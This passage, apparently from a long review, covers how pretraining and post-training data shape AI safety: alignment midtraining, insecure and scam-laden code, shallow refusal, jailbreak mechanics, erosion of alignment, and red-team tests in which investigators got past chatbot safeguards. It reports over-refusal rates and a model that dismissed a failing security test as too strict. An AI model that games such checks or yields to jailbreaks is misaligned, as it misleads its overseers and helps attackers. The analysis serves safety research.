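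The two companies' results are compatible. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour, and its later reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI's documents described particular choices, and its later training rewarded only correct solutions.

### When later examples disagree

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of training holds up against conflicting examples in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens describing clerks who follow a charter of fair-allocation rules. They then gave it 8,192 practice assignments in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

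When the charter later required a crew other than the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the experiment, replacing 164 of the practice assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. This time the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the rules about as often as before.

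The 164 examples that conflicted with the charter could have such a large effect because the other 98% of the 8,192 assignments fit both motives, so choosing the cheapest crew explained every example and following the charter did not. But conflicting examples weakened the trained motive even when the practice set contained equal numbers favouring the charter and the lowest price.

The midtraining also generalized only partly to rules that the practice assignments did not cover. The model followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. The world is artificial and most versions were trained only once, so the exact figures may not apply to a commercial model. Still, a developer would have seen little sign in the conversations that the model's choices had changed.

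### Whether writers should worry

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI deceives its developers, and has faced complaints that such writing could bring about what it describes. Its essay *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) argues in response that post-training influences a model's behaviour much more than pretraining does. For example, Claude mostly acts like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and seldom like a film villain. The essay also cites an Anthropic experiment in which training on documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tasks made it cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

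The essay's other main argument is that one more story would add almost nothing to the training data. A story of 3,000 tokens would be about six billionths of a 500-billion-token corpus. It would take roughly 1.7 million such stories to match the volume of misaligned documents added during pretraining in the four-model experiment. This is a good reason for an individual author not to worry, but it doesn't show that the combined effect of all writing about AI is small.

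Text about a specific model may be an exception. Few pages describe how any one model behaves, so a small number of them could have a large influence, much as a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor with a rare trigger. The transcripts that affected Claude 4 fit this pattern. AI Futures Project mentions that an expert it consulted had a similar concern.

The disagreement matters most for situations that post-training doesn't cover. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's concern that the problem could become far worse once models regard themselves as superhuman, because pretraining text appears to portray superhuman AI much more negatively. AI Futures Project expects the opposite trend, arguing that developers will spend a growing share of their computing power on rewarding models for solving hard problems, and that this will teach models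 to seek success and power regardless of how stories portray AI.

Geodesic Research, the group that led the four-model experiment, now also regards long reinforcement learning as a likely source of misalignment. It reports that AI companies already use alignment pretraining in their products, but it no longer presents the method as a complete solution, partly because the benefits have been weaker in replications. The group is now training larger models on aligned documents, then applying reinforcement learning on agent tasks to see how much of the good behaviour remains.

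## How ordinary prompts produce unsafe outputs

Models can do harm in routine situations as well as in unusual ones like the blackmail and sabotage tests. For example, someone might ask for help with an essay or a web form when the most likely continuation is unsafe. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much here, because the request itself is harmless.

### Innocent openings

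Early evidence came from Gehman and colleagues, who found in 2020 that five language models, including GPT-3, often produced toxic text after non-toxic prompts. When a model generated 25 continuations of a prompt, the chance that at least one was toxic ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 across the models. The lowest figure came from a model set to write in the style of Wikipedia, so even that style offered little protection.

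All five models produced highly toxic text in response to the same 1,225 prompts. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". An opening quotation mark probably matters because quoted speech comes next, and people quoted on the web are often ruder than the writers quoting them.

The extra pretraining that changed GPT-2's unprompted writing also changed how it continued non-toxic prompts. Its chance of a toxic continuation fell from 0.48 to 0.23 after pretraining on non-toxic documents and rose to 0.77 after pretraining on toxic ones. Blocking every word on a list of obscenities lowered the chance only from 0.48 to 0.43.

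### The HAVOC test

These models are now obsolete, and the toxicity score mainly captured rudeness. In 2025 Mendu and colleagues used the pages from their web audit to build HAVOC, a test that also covers misinformation, illegal activities and self-harm. It gives a model 10,376 openings to continue. To create them, a language model extracted passages related to a known kind of harm, then cut each one off at a point intended to make a toxic continuation as likely as possible.

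The team tested six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. None had received safety training. Each model continued each opening for up to 200 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. GPT-4o then labelled each opening alone and with its continuation. The researchers call a toxic result a leak.

| Type of leak | Label of the opening | Average leak rate, per cent |
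|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Safe | 9.64 |
| Passive | Safe or topical | 12.31 |
| Provocative | Toxic | 76.23 |
| Overall | Any | 26.76 |

The overall rate depends heavily on how many of the openings were toxic. If t is that share, the definitions imply

12.31 × (1 − t) + 76.23 × t = 26.76

which gives t = 0.23. Toxic openings therefore account for nearly two-thirds of all the leaks. If only 4% of the openings had been toxic, roughly the share of toxic pages on the web, the same leak rates would give an overall figure of about 15%.

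The provocative rate is hard to interpret because the second label covers the opening as well as the continuation. If an opening praises starvation, the combined text may count as toxic even when the model adds something harmless.

Some of the published labels also look doubtful. One opening says a researcher found that microwaves damage DNA and can lead to cancer, and GPT-4o labelled it topical. A Gemma model continued it with an irrelevant remark about European women being reserved, which counted as toxic. The remark is a stereotype, but the alarming health claim was already in the opening.

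Labelling errors could account for many of the neutral leaks. GPT-4o's scores on the OpenAI collection of short texts imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the non-toxic ones. It flagged under 10% of all results from HAVOC's safe openings, so its error rate there must have been lower, but the researchers don't report the rate.

HAVOC shows that base models can turn safe openings into harmful text, but its 9.64% figure is a poor estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the openings came from passages chosen for their connection to a harm. By comparison, the image models discussed earlier produced unsafe images for about 1% of prompts that were simply harmless. In HAVOC, passive leaks were most common for self-inflicted harm (14.8%) and ideological harm (13.7%), and least common for hate and violence (7.3%). Part of the difference may be that a dangerous diet tip or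 a false medical claim can follow naturally from a calm paragraph about health.

### How an insecure pattern becomes the likeliest one

Computer code is the clearest practical case, because people run what the model writes and a flaw can often be demonstrated.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI model for a function that checks whether a username exists in a database. The quick way is to paste whatever the visitor typed into the database command. This works for "alice", but in an attack called SQL injection, someone can type text that the database will treat as part of the command, and so read or delete other people's records. The safe way is to put a placeholder in the command and send the username separately, so that the database treats it only as data.

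Public code contains both versions, and the insecure one rarely comes with a warning. As in the drain thread, the writer didn't know about the danger or didn't think it mattered.

If 70 of every 100 relevant examples use the insecure version, a model that imitates them perfectly will write it 70% of the time. Programming tools often make a model choose the most likely token at each step. If a single token decides between the two versions, the model will then write the insecure one every time. This setting makes common harms more frequent. It also suppresses rare ones, so a 4% chance of an insult would fall to zero.

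*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, identifies the root of the problem as the many insecure patterns in public code, which make models most likely to write code that works but is insecure. The survey does not test this claim. Training a model to pass tests won't necessarily make its code secure, since both versions of the username function pass a test that only checks whether "alice" exists.

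### Tests of the training-data explanation

The most direct test is to train the same model with and without the flawed code. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quality In, Quality Out*, using 4.4 million Python functions from a public collection. Semgrep, a program that scans code for known bad patterns, found at least one problem in 4.98% of the functions. The team fine-tuned one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the full set and another on the set without the flagged functions or those with syntax errors.

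Each model wrote its own version of the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first model's functions and 2.16% of the second's. The cleaning did not measurably reduce correctness. The first model solved 51% of a standard set of programming problems, and the second solved 50%.

Most of these problems were bad habits such as useless code, and only a minority were security problems. The published breakdown implies that security problems fell from about 5,000 to about 2,800, or 45%, while problems of all kinds fell by 69%. Training data evidently influences security, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

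Improta and colleagues couldn't eliminate the flaws completely because they couldn't clean the 2 trillion tokens, mostly code, on which both models had already been pretrained. They also used the same scanner, Semgrep, to clean the data and to grade the results, so flaws it doesn't recognise stayed in the training set and went uncounted in the output. In a manual check of 400 flagged problems, nearly 98% were real matches.

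Even a real match can be harmless in context. In one example, the prompt was for a column of hashes (short codes computed from longer data) based on vehicle listing numbers. The first model used MD5, an old method that attackers can defeat, and the second used the stronger SHA-256. MD5 is dangerous for protecting passwords but may be fine for labelling rows in a table of cars. The code alone doesn't show what the programmer will use the hashes for.

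In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a similar but much weaker test. A different scanner, Bandit, flagged 6,965 of 113,811 Python functions, or 6%. They fine-tuned one copy of CodeT5, an older code model, on all the functions and another on only the unflagged ones, then gave both models five prompts. For three of the prompts, both models wrote code too broken to assess. For a fourth, both wrote safe code.

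Only the username check showed a difference. The model trained on all the code pasted the username into the database command. The model trained on filtered code used placeholders, but it repeated them so many times that its command needed repair. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak. One prompt can't show that filtering caused the difference, but the result agrees with the larger experiment.

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and found ten that connect vulnerable training code to vulnerable output. The ten vary widely in what they can establish. One counted 19,944 files in a training corpus that had a known vulnerability fixed in later versions of the files, which shows that a model could have learned the flaws but not that it did. Another planted malicious examples in training data and used a trigger to make the model reproduce them,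 which shows that deliberate poisoning works.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes an experiment that recreated situations in which human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. GitHub's Copilot assistant reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the later fix. This is what we would expect if Copilot imitates its training data, although nobody has tested this by changing the data.

Newer models sometimes copy at greater length. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models. Claude Fable 5 reproduced existing public code, including its vulnerability, word for word more often than the others. Copying doesn't explain all the failures, though. Kimi-K3 left out any protection that the specification didn't mention, and when its own tests revealed a security problem, it wrote that the test was too strict. The audit looked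 only at failures, so it doesn't measure how common either problem is.

A single bad example in the prompt seems to affect outputs much less than many bad examples in the training data. *SoK* (2025) reports that models shown one piece of vulnerable code mostly did not copy the flaw, and that showing them a corrected version instead made no difference.

### How often models write insecure code

Published rates of vulnerable code vary widely because they depend on which tasks researchers choose and how they look for flaws. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested seven models on 500 security-sensitive coding tasks each. The study's scanner found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The rate also varied by type of task, from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic.

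For 1,055 of the vulnerabilities, the scanner used a mathematical solver to find an input that would trigger the fault. A typical case is a C program that reserves memory for n whole numbers with the command malloc(n * sizeof(int)). Each number takes 4 bytes. If the computer stores the total in 32 bits, any total above 2^32 − 1 wraps around and starts again from zero. With n = 2^30 + 1, the true total is 2^32 + 4 bytes, so the program reserves only 4 bytes and writes past the end of them when it stores more than a billion numbers.

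The proof depends on its assumptions, and this multiplication would not wrap around on a 64-bit system, which can hold much larger totals. Blain and Noiseux tried to trigger seven selected vulnerabilities in running programs and succeeded with six. They also founded the company that makes the scanner, and they report as a main result that it found flaws six other tools missed, so an independent check would be valuable.

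Asking for secure code had little effect. On a separate set of 50 tasks, telling five models to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow lowered the average rate of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, or 10 fewer out of 250. One model's rate fell by 12 percentage points and another's rose by 2. The rate for memory tasks hardly changed.

The models could often recognize the flaws they had produced. When Blain and Noiseux asked models to review 89 of the proven vulnerabilities in their own code, the models identified 70. Next-token training may explain this. Security reviews on the web discuss flaws, whereas ordinary code usually contains them without comment, so a request for a review leads the model to imitate a more careful kind of document.

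Blain and Noiseux argue that models learned the unsafe memory pattern from C code on the internet, which they say mostly lacks the necessary check. They inferred this without examining any training data or training a model on different code.

In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) also measured flaws in models' output without testing where the flaws came from. They asked models for ordinary Python programs, told them to write secure production code, and described the weakness to avoid. The models still produced a recognisable vulnerability 23% of the time, and 12.7% of all outputs were vulnerable but passed tests of whether the program worked. The team built its prompt collection by keeping prompts that had already led to flaws, so the 23% is not a typical rate.

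The figure was lower in a sample of 203 real tasks that developers had given to coding agents. In 22 of them (11%), the agents introduced at least one new flaw that the scanner recognised, and in 4 they removed one. The scanner misses some kinds of flaw, so the true share may be higher.

More specific instructions helped more. Einstein and colleagues used an automated process that showed a language model examples of vulnerable code and had it repeatedly revise the standing instructions. The best resulting instructions cut the rate of vulnerabilities by 48% with little effect on whether the programs worked. Models can evidently write safer code than they do by default, but a general request for security often isn't enough.

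Other measurements find high rates of insecure code. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) cites a report by the security company Veracode, in which code from more than a hundred models failed security tests 44% of the time, with almost no improvement over four years. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes BaxBench, a benchmark that attacks generated web applications after confirming that they work. The attacks succeeded against about half of the working applications.

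The measured rate of unsafe outputs can change several-fold depending on how they are detected. The same paper describes a study of Copilot's code in which an automatic tool found the expected weakness in 18% of samples and people found it in 74%. Comparing rates from different studies therefore gives little evidence about which model is safer.

### Scam addresses in working code

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user wanted a script to buy a cryptocurrency through pump.fun, a popular trading site. Pump.fun is legitimate but had no official service that let programs trade on it. ChatGPT wrote code that sent the user's private key, the secret that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, to an address run by scammers. The user kept working with ChatGPT to fix errors until the code ran. Within 30 minutes, someone had emptied the wallet, taking about $2,500.

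*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba et al., 2026) reports that the scammers had spread documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. No official service existed, so there was little genuine documentation, and the fake pages could make up most of the text on this narrow subject while being a tiny part of the web. Similarly, poisoned documents can make up most of the text that contains a rare trigger.

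To find out whether this was an isolated case, the team started with databases of known scam sites and retrieved 28,570 pages that were still accessible. Language models used each page's text to generate programming tasks for which the page might seem useful. Four models, in some cases the same ones that had generated the tasks, then wrote code for more than 265,000 of them, and three security services checked every web address in the code.

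On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The combined rates for each model were 4.5% for GPT-4o, 4.4% for GPT-4o mini, 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8% for Llama 4 Scout. Every task came from a scam page and many concerned cryptocurrency, so these rates don't represent programming requests in general.

The team then tested seven models released in 2025 on 1,377 prompts that had led all four models to output malicious addresses. Three of the researchers had checked that the prompts read like normal developer requests. The table shows the results as percentages.

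| Model | Malicious, all prompts | Malicious, completed programs | Blocked by content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9 | 22.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3 | 37.8 | 8.4 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4 | 44.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4 | 45.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 0.9 |

Chen and colleagues call this a stress test because they chose prompts that had caused the problem before. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best mainly because its content filter blocked two-fifths of the requests. Among completed programs, Gemini's rate did not differ significantly from GPT-5's. A developer with an honest task would see many of those blocks as over-refusal.

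The results change little when the less ordinary prompts are left out, namely the quarter that mentioned a scam site's address or name. On the other 1,035 prompts, GPT-5 produced malicious addresses 20.6% of the time and DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 48.8%.

The models wrote this code without searching the web, so they must have produced the addresses from what they had learned in training. Chen and colleagues conclude that scam pages have contaminated the training data of the whole industry. This is likely, but the researchers couldn't inspect the data to confirm it. Scammers choose names that sound official, so a model might sometimes invent a plausible address that a scammer has registered. Searching a training corpus for each address would distinguish memorized addresses from invented ones.

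General safety filters miss most of these programs because the code looks harmless unless you know who owns the address. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Checking each address against a list of known scams would be more effective, though it would miss new ones. During the audit, the researchers found malicious sites that were missing from their own databases, and the maintainers of one database have since added 62 of them.

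### Health advice and live search

Bad health advice is harder to trace to its source than a scam address. A 2025 case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning.

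His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the text the model learned from may have been correct. The answer seems to have left out that context, although nobody has identified the training text involved.

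Many chatbots now search the web before answering, which adds another source of error. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, included a suggestion to add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Readers traced the advice to an old joke on Reddit. The cause is often less obvious. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that AI Overviews had included advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what specialists advise. The mistake could have come from a page the system found, from the model's training, or from a poor summary of accurate pages.

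Asking the same question with and without search can help separate these causes. Each version needs to be run several times because answers vary between attempts. If the error still appears without search, the model can produce it from training alone. If it appears only with search, the next step is to check whether the retrieved pages contain it.

A search engine can remove a bad page from its results within hours, but a model that learned from the page may keep repeating its content even after the page is gone.

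Search can also correct mistakes learned in training. Chen and colleagues let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check the safety of every address in its code. On their 1,377 prompts, the share of programs with malicious addresses fell from 50.0% to 29.4%.

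## Why adversarial prompts recover what safety training suppressed

The people who got scam code or bad dietary advice had asked for something harmless. A harmful request usually gets a refusal, but the model may still be able to produce the answer. Post-training mainly changes which replies are likely and leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining in place, so a prompt that shifts the probabilities again can bring out the answer.

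### Changing the odds of a refusal

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning usually penalise a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, partly so that it keeps its general abilities. When training maximises a score minus such a penalty, the ideal result is

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply, r is the score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the old probability of every reply by a positive number, so a harmful reply that the old model could write may become very unlikely but never impossible.

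Suppose there are only two replies, one that complies and one that refuses. Let s be the extra score that refusing earns for safety, and h the extra score that complying earns for helpfulness. With β = 1,

new odds of complying = old odds × exp(h − s)

If the old model complied 60% of the time, and s is 7 and h is 1, the new model complies 0.4% of the time. The rate rises to 17% if a different prompt raises h to 5, or if h stays at 1 and s falls to 3. The model's knowledge of the subject does not change. Real training only approximates this ideal, and nobody can read s and h directly from a model, but the formula distinguishes refusals that fail because h rises from those that fail because s falls.

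### Competing aims and narrow coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described both in 2023. They called the first competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe, which corresponds to a higher h. They called the second mismatched generalisation, where safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining does. A model learns to read a wide range of languages, formats and styles from the web, but its refusal examples cover only some of them. It may understand a request in one of the others but have little training to refuse it, so s is low.

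In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) drew on that work when they compared three ways of teaching refusal to three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the second added written reasoning about whether each request was harmful, and the third was ORPO, a form of preference tuning. The table gives, in per cent, the attack success rate on two sets of harmful prompts, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that each model refused.

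| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuning | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1, with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1, preference tuning | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2, base | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuning | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma 2, with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
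| Gemma 2, preference tuning | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3, base | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuning | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3, preference tuning | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Nguyen and colleagues chose WildJailbreak to represent attacks unlike the training data. Fine-tuning with reasoning cut Llama's rate by nine-tenths on StrongREJECT but by less than a fifth on WildJailbreak. Mismatched generalisation would produce that pattern, although the two test sets also differ in other ways.

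Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama refuse 59.6% of the harmless prompts, yet the model still fulfilled 47.8% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. One would expect both errors if it had learned to react more to how a request looks than to its purpose.

Preference tuning gave the lowest attack success rates in every column. Differences in the training data may partly explain this. Preference tuning needs pairs of answers, so it used a separate set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods shared a set of 20,000, of which 16,000 were harmless.

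### Refusal in the first few words

Safety training can also leave most of a reply unchanged. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

The researchers then tested the base models, which had no safety training and gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When the researchers supplied the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue, those figures fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. This made the base models look nearly as safe as the chat models, although they had learned nothing new about harm. People who write that opening seldom go on to comply, so ordinary next-token prediction is enough to complete the refusal.

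To find out whether real safety training relies on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the chat and base models' predictions at each position k:

D_k = Σ p_chat(v | x, y_<k) log [p_chat(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k)]

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now measured one token at a time. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. So if a reply starts with something other than a refusal, the chat model's later predictions are close to the base model's, and little steers the reply back toward a refusal.

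The cause seems to be that the training data contains few examples of a model starting a harmful answer and then refusing. People who write example answers don't write them that way. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself writes, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer. If it does so once in 1,000 replies, 10,000 training replies contain about ten chances to correct what follows.

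Qi and colleagues filled this gap with training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This often made the models more robust, which supports their explanation. The study's chat models are old and small, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still relies on Qi and colleagues' finding to describe current safety training as shallow. Its remedy is to train the model to assess the request and record a decision before replying. A model trained this way differs from the version without this training across the whole assessment.

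A model with shallow refusal can still detect harm after the first sentence of its reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activity partway through a reply, at inserted copies of the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A simple classifier could use this activity to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and it did so more easily the further the reply had gone, so the models had information about harm that they weren't using to stop.

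The training method affects where a network represents refusal internally, as well as where refusal appears in a reply. Nguyen and colleagues found that in Llama and Qwen, the internal signal for refusal peaked in the middle layers after ordinary fine-tuning or preference tuning. When the training data included reasoning, the signal rose gradually through the network. They wanted refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, doesn't reduce general ability, and can be corrected by developers with small edits. No method achieved all three.

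### Drifting back towards pretraining

Safety training can wear off when someone trains the model further, even on harmless data. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the large amount of pretraining text. They use the term elasticity to mean that a pretrained model's original behaviour is hard to change and tends to return after it has been changed.

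Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. Suppose it has limited capacity and must compress a large pretraining set D₁, a smaller alignment set D₂, and a little new data D₃. As D₃ grows, compression gets worse for both older sets, but at different speeds. Up to a constant factor,

rate of loss on D₂ = (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of loss on D₁

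Ji and colleagues compare pretraining and post-training to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. The smaller dataset corresponds to the weaker spring. Olmo 3's pretraining mix was about 130 times the size of its post-training data, so by this rule its post-training behaviour would degrade roughly 130 times as fast as its pretraining behaviour. The ratio would be larger for refusals alone, because only part of the post-training data concerned safety.

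The experiments are broadly consistent with the theory. With further training, models lost their aligned behaviour quickly at first, then much more slowly as they approached their pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training a model back towards its unaligned behaviour consistently gave a lower loss than training it towards aligned behaviour, and models with more training on good examples did better at first but deteriorated faster when later trained on bad ones.

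This last result does not necessarily conflict with Qi and colleagues' advice to make safety training deeper. They use "deep" for training that affects later parts of a reply, whereas Ji and colleagues use it for a larger change from the base model. Also, a model that loses its refusals faster can still end up with more of them if it started with more.

Qi and colleagues offer another explanation for why refusal can be lost so quickly. When they trained the Llama 2 chat model on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the first few tokens of its replies changed most. If refusal depends on those few tokens, further training only has to change them to remove it.

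### The last text before post-training

Ji and colleagues' theorem treats the model as if it learned all its data together, so the order of training has no effect. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show that order can matter a great deal. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

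All six models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and they became almost equally good at refusing. They then went through the same preference tuning, which rewarded helpful answers and did not target safety. The researchers measured erosion, the drop in the refusal rate between these two stages.

The table gives erosion in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests. For the last two columns, the team gave models both web text and safety text, in opposite orders. That web text came from a different collection, so the fair comparisons are between the first two columns and between the last two.

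| Test set | Web text | Safety text | Web, then safety | Safety, then web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The model that finished on ordinary web text lost 32 points of refusal on average, although nobody was trying to weaken it. Competition between helpfulness and safety could explain that loss, but refusals can apparently also fade simply because later training never rewards them. When Lu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to teach the models to find greatest common divisors, a task that doesn't reward compliance with dangerous requests, the web-text model still lost 16.9 points, compared with 6.1 for the safety-text model.

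Safety text reduced the loss only when training ended on it. Memorised refusals don't explain the protection, because another copy of the model gained almost nothing overall from training on writing about how AI ought to behave, which contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text. Mathematics and a second kind of web text gave no protection, while artificial educational text gave some on two of the three tests.

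A developer who examined the models only after supervised fine-tuning would have judged them interchangeable. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who releases a model report what it was last trained on. Similarly, Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model kept more of its safety after fine-tuning on harmless data than a conventionally trained model did.

It is unclear how useful the method would be at full scale. The protection averaged 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equalled 1% of the earlier training. It fell to 3.0 points at 0.1%, with large variation between runs, and to about 0.5 points at 0.0125%, in a model that had trained on 4 trillion tokens. For Olmo 3, 1% would be about 59 billion tokens. The safety collection had only 219 million unique tokens, so a developer would have to repeat it about 270 times or produce much more safety data.

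The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were. Many of the extra refusals may have replaced answers that would have been harmless.

### Why unlearning is fragile

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a poison, while keeping the rest. Developers usually judge it as they judge refusal training, by checking that the model no longer gives the answer. This test may not distinguish a model that has lost the recipe from one that has learned not to produce it.

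Retraining a model can show whether it has lost harmful knowledge or only stopped expressing it. A model that had lost the knowledge would relearn it about as slowly as a model that never had it. If a little further training restores it, most of the knowledge was still there. Models whose developers kept harmful material out of pretraining resist such retraining better.

Unlearning is fragile partly because it makes only small changes to a network. Nguyen and colleagues cite 2024 research by Jain and colleagues that attributed the failures of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and unlearning to minimal changes in the feed-forward layers, which make up much of a language model.

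Related knowledge also makes unlearning difficult. In MedSafetyWorld, models gave harmful answers that they had never read, apparently by reversing safe statements. An unlearning procedure could remove the knowledge in one sentence but leave everything a model needs to work it out again. Removing the related facts as well would remove more useful knowledge, as stricter filtering did in that experiment.

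### Two tests of deployed systems

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, describes covert tests of AI systems in *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026). That spring, its staff asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. Each produced detailed information that someone could use to cause serious harm in less than 12 hours of testing. The systems' safeguards responses included refusing, removing information and suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them.

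GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible. This is stronger evidence than a test in which another AI model grades the answers. It shows that four widely used systems could fail in this way, but one plan from each is too few to estimate how often they do.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 on a broader test by the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism. The group put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about causing mass casualties, so a model could refuse almost every request and still fail.

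The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) includes models that third parties had modified to remove their safeguards, all of which failed, so three in five isn't a failure rate for commercial chatbots. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before such a modification and about 3 afterwards. The modification suppresses refusals without teaching the model about terrorism, so the original model must already have contained much of the information it refused to give.

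The organisation found more than 29,000 collections of files advertised as uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested.

Some models give harmful help without an elaborate adversarial prompt. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, a press release about an earlier test of 27 leading models, says that around a third of the models' responses would have given an attacker usable help. The organization's director stressed that the testers asked simple questions without any build-up.

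Neither the GAO test nor the October test traced any answer to its source documents. The chatbots GAO tested can also search the web, so some of the information may have come from live pages instead of training. GAO says the information "wasn't new" and that the systems' contribution was combining it into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. A plan assembled from reference works, news reports and public records might not depend on any toxic page, and a filter that removed every toxic page would leave those sources in the corpus.

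## Removing harmful material before training

Data filtering tries to keep a model from learning harmful answers. Refusal training leaves those answers in the model, where an adversarial prompt can recover them. A model that never learned a harmful answer can give it only by working it out from what it did learn or by finding it somewhere else.

Safety filtering targets specific material, such as information that would help someone make a biological weapon, while the cleaning used to build C4 and FineWeb was more general. Since 2025, several teams have trained models with and without such material to measure its effect.

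### From a target to a filtered corpus

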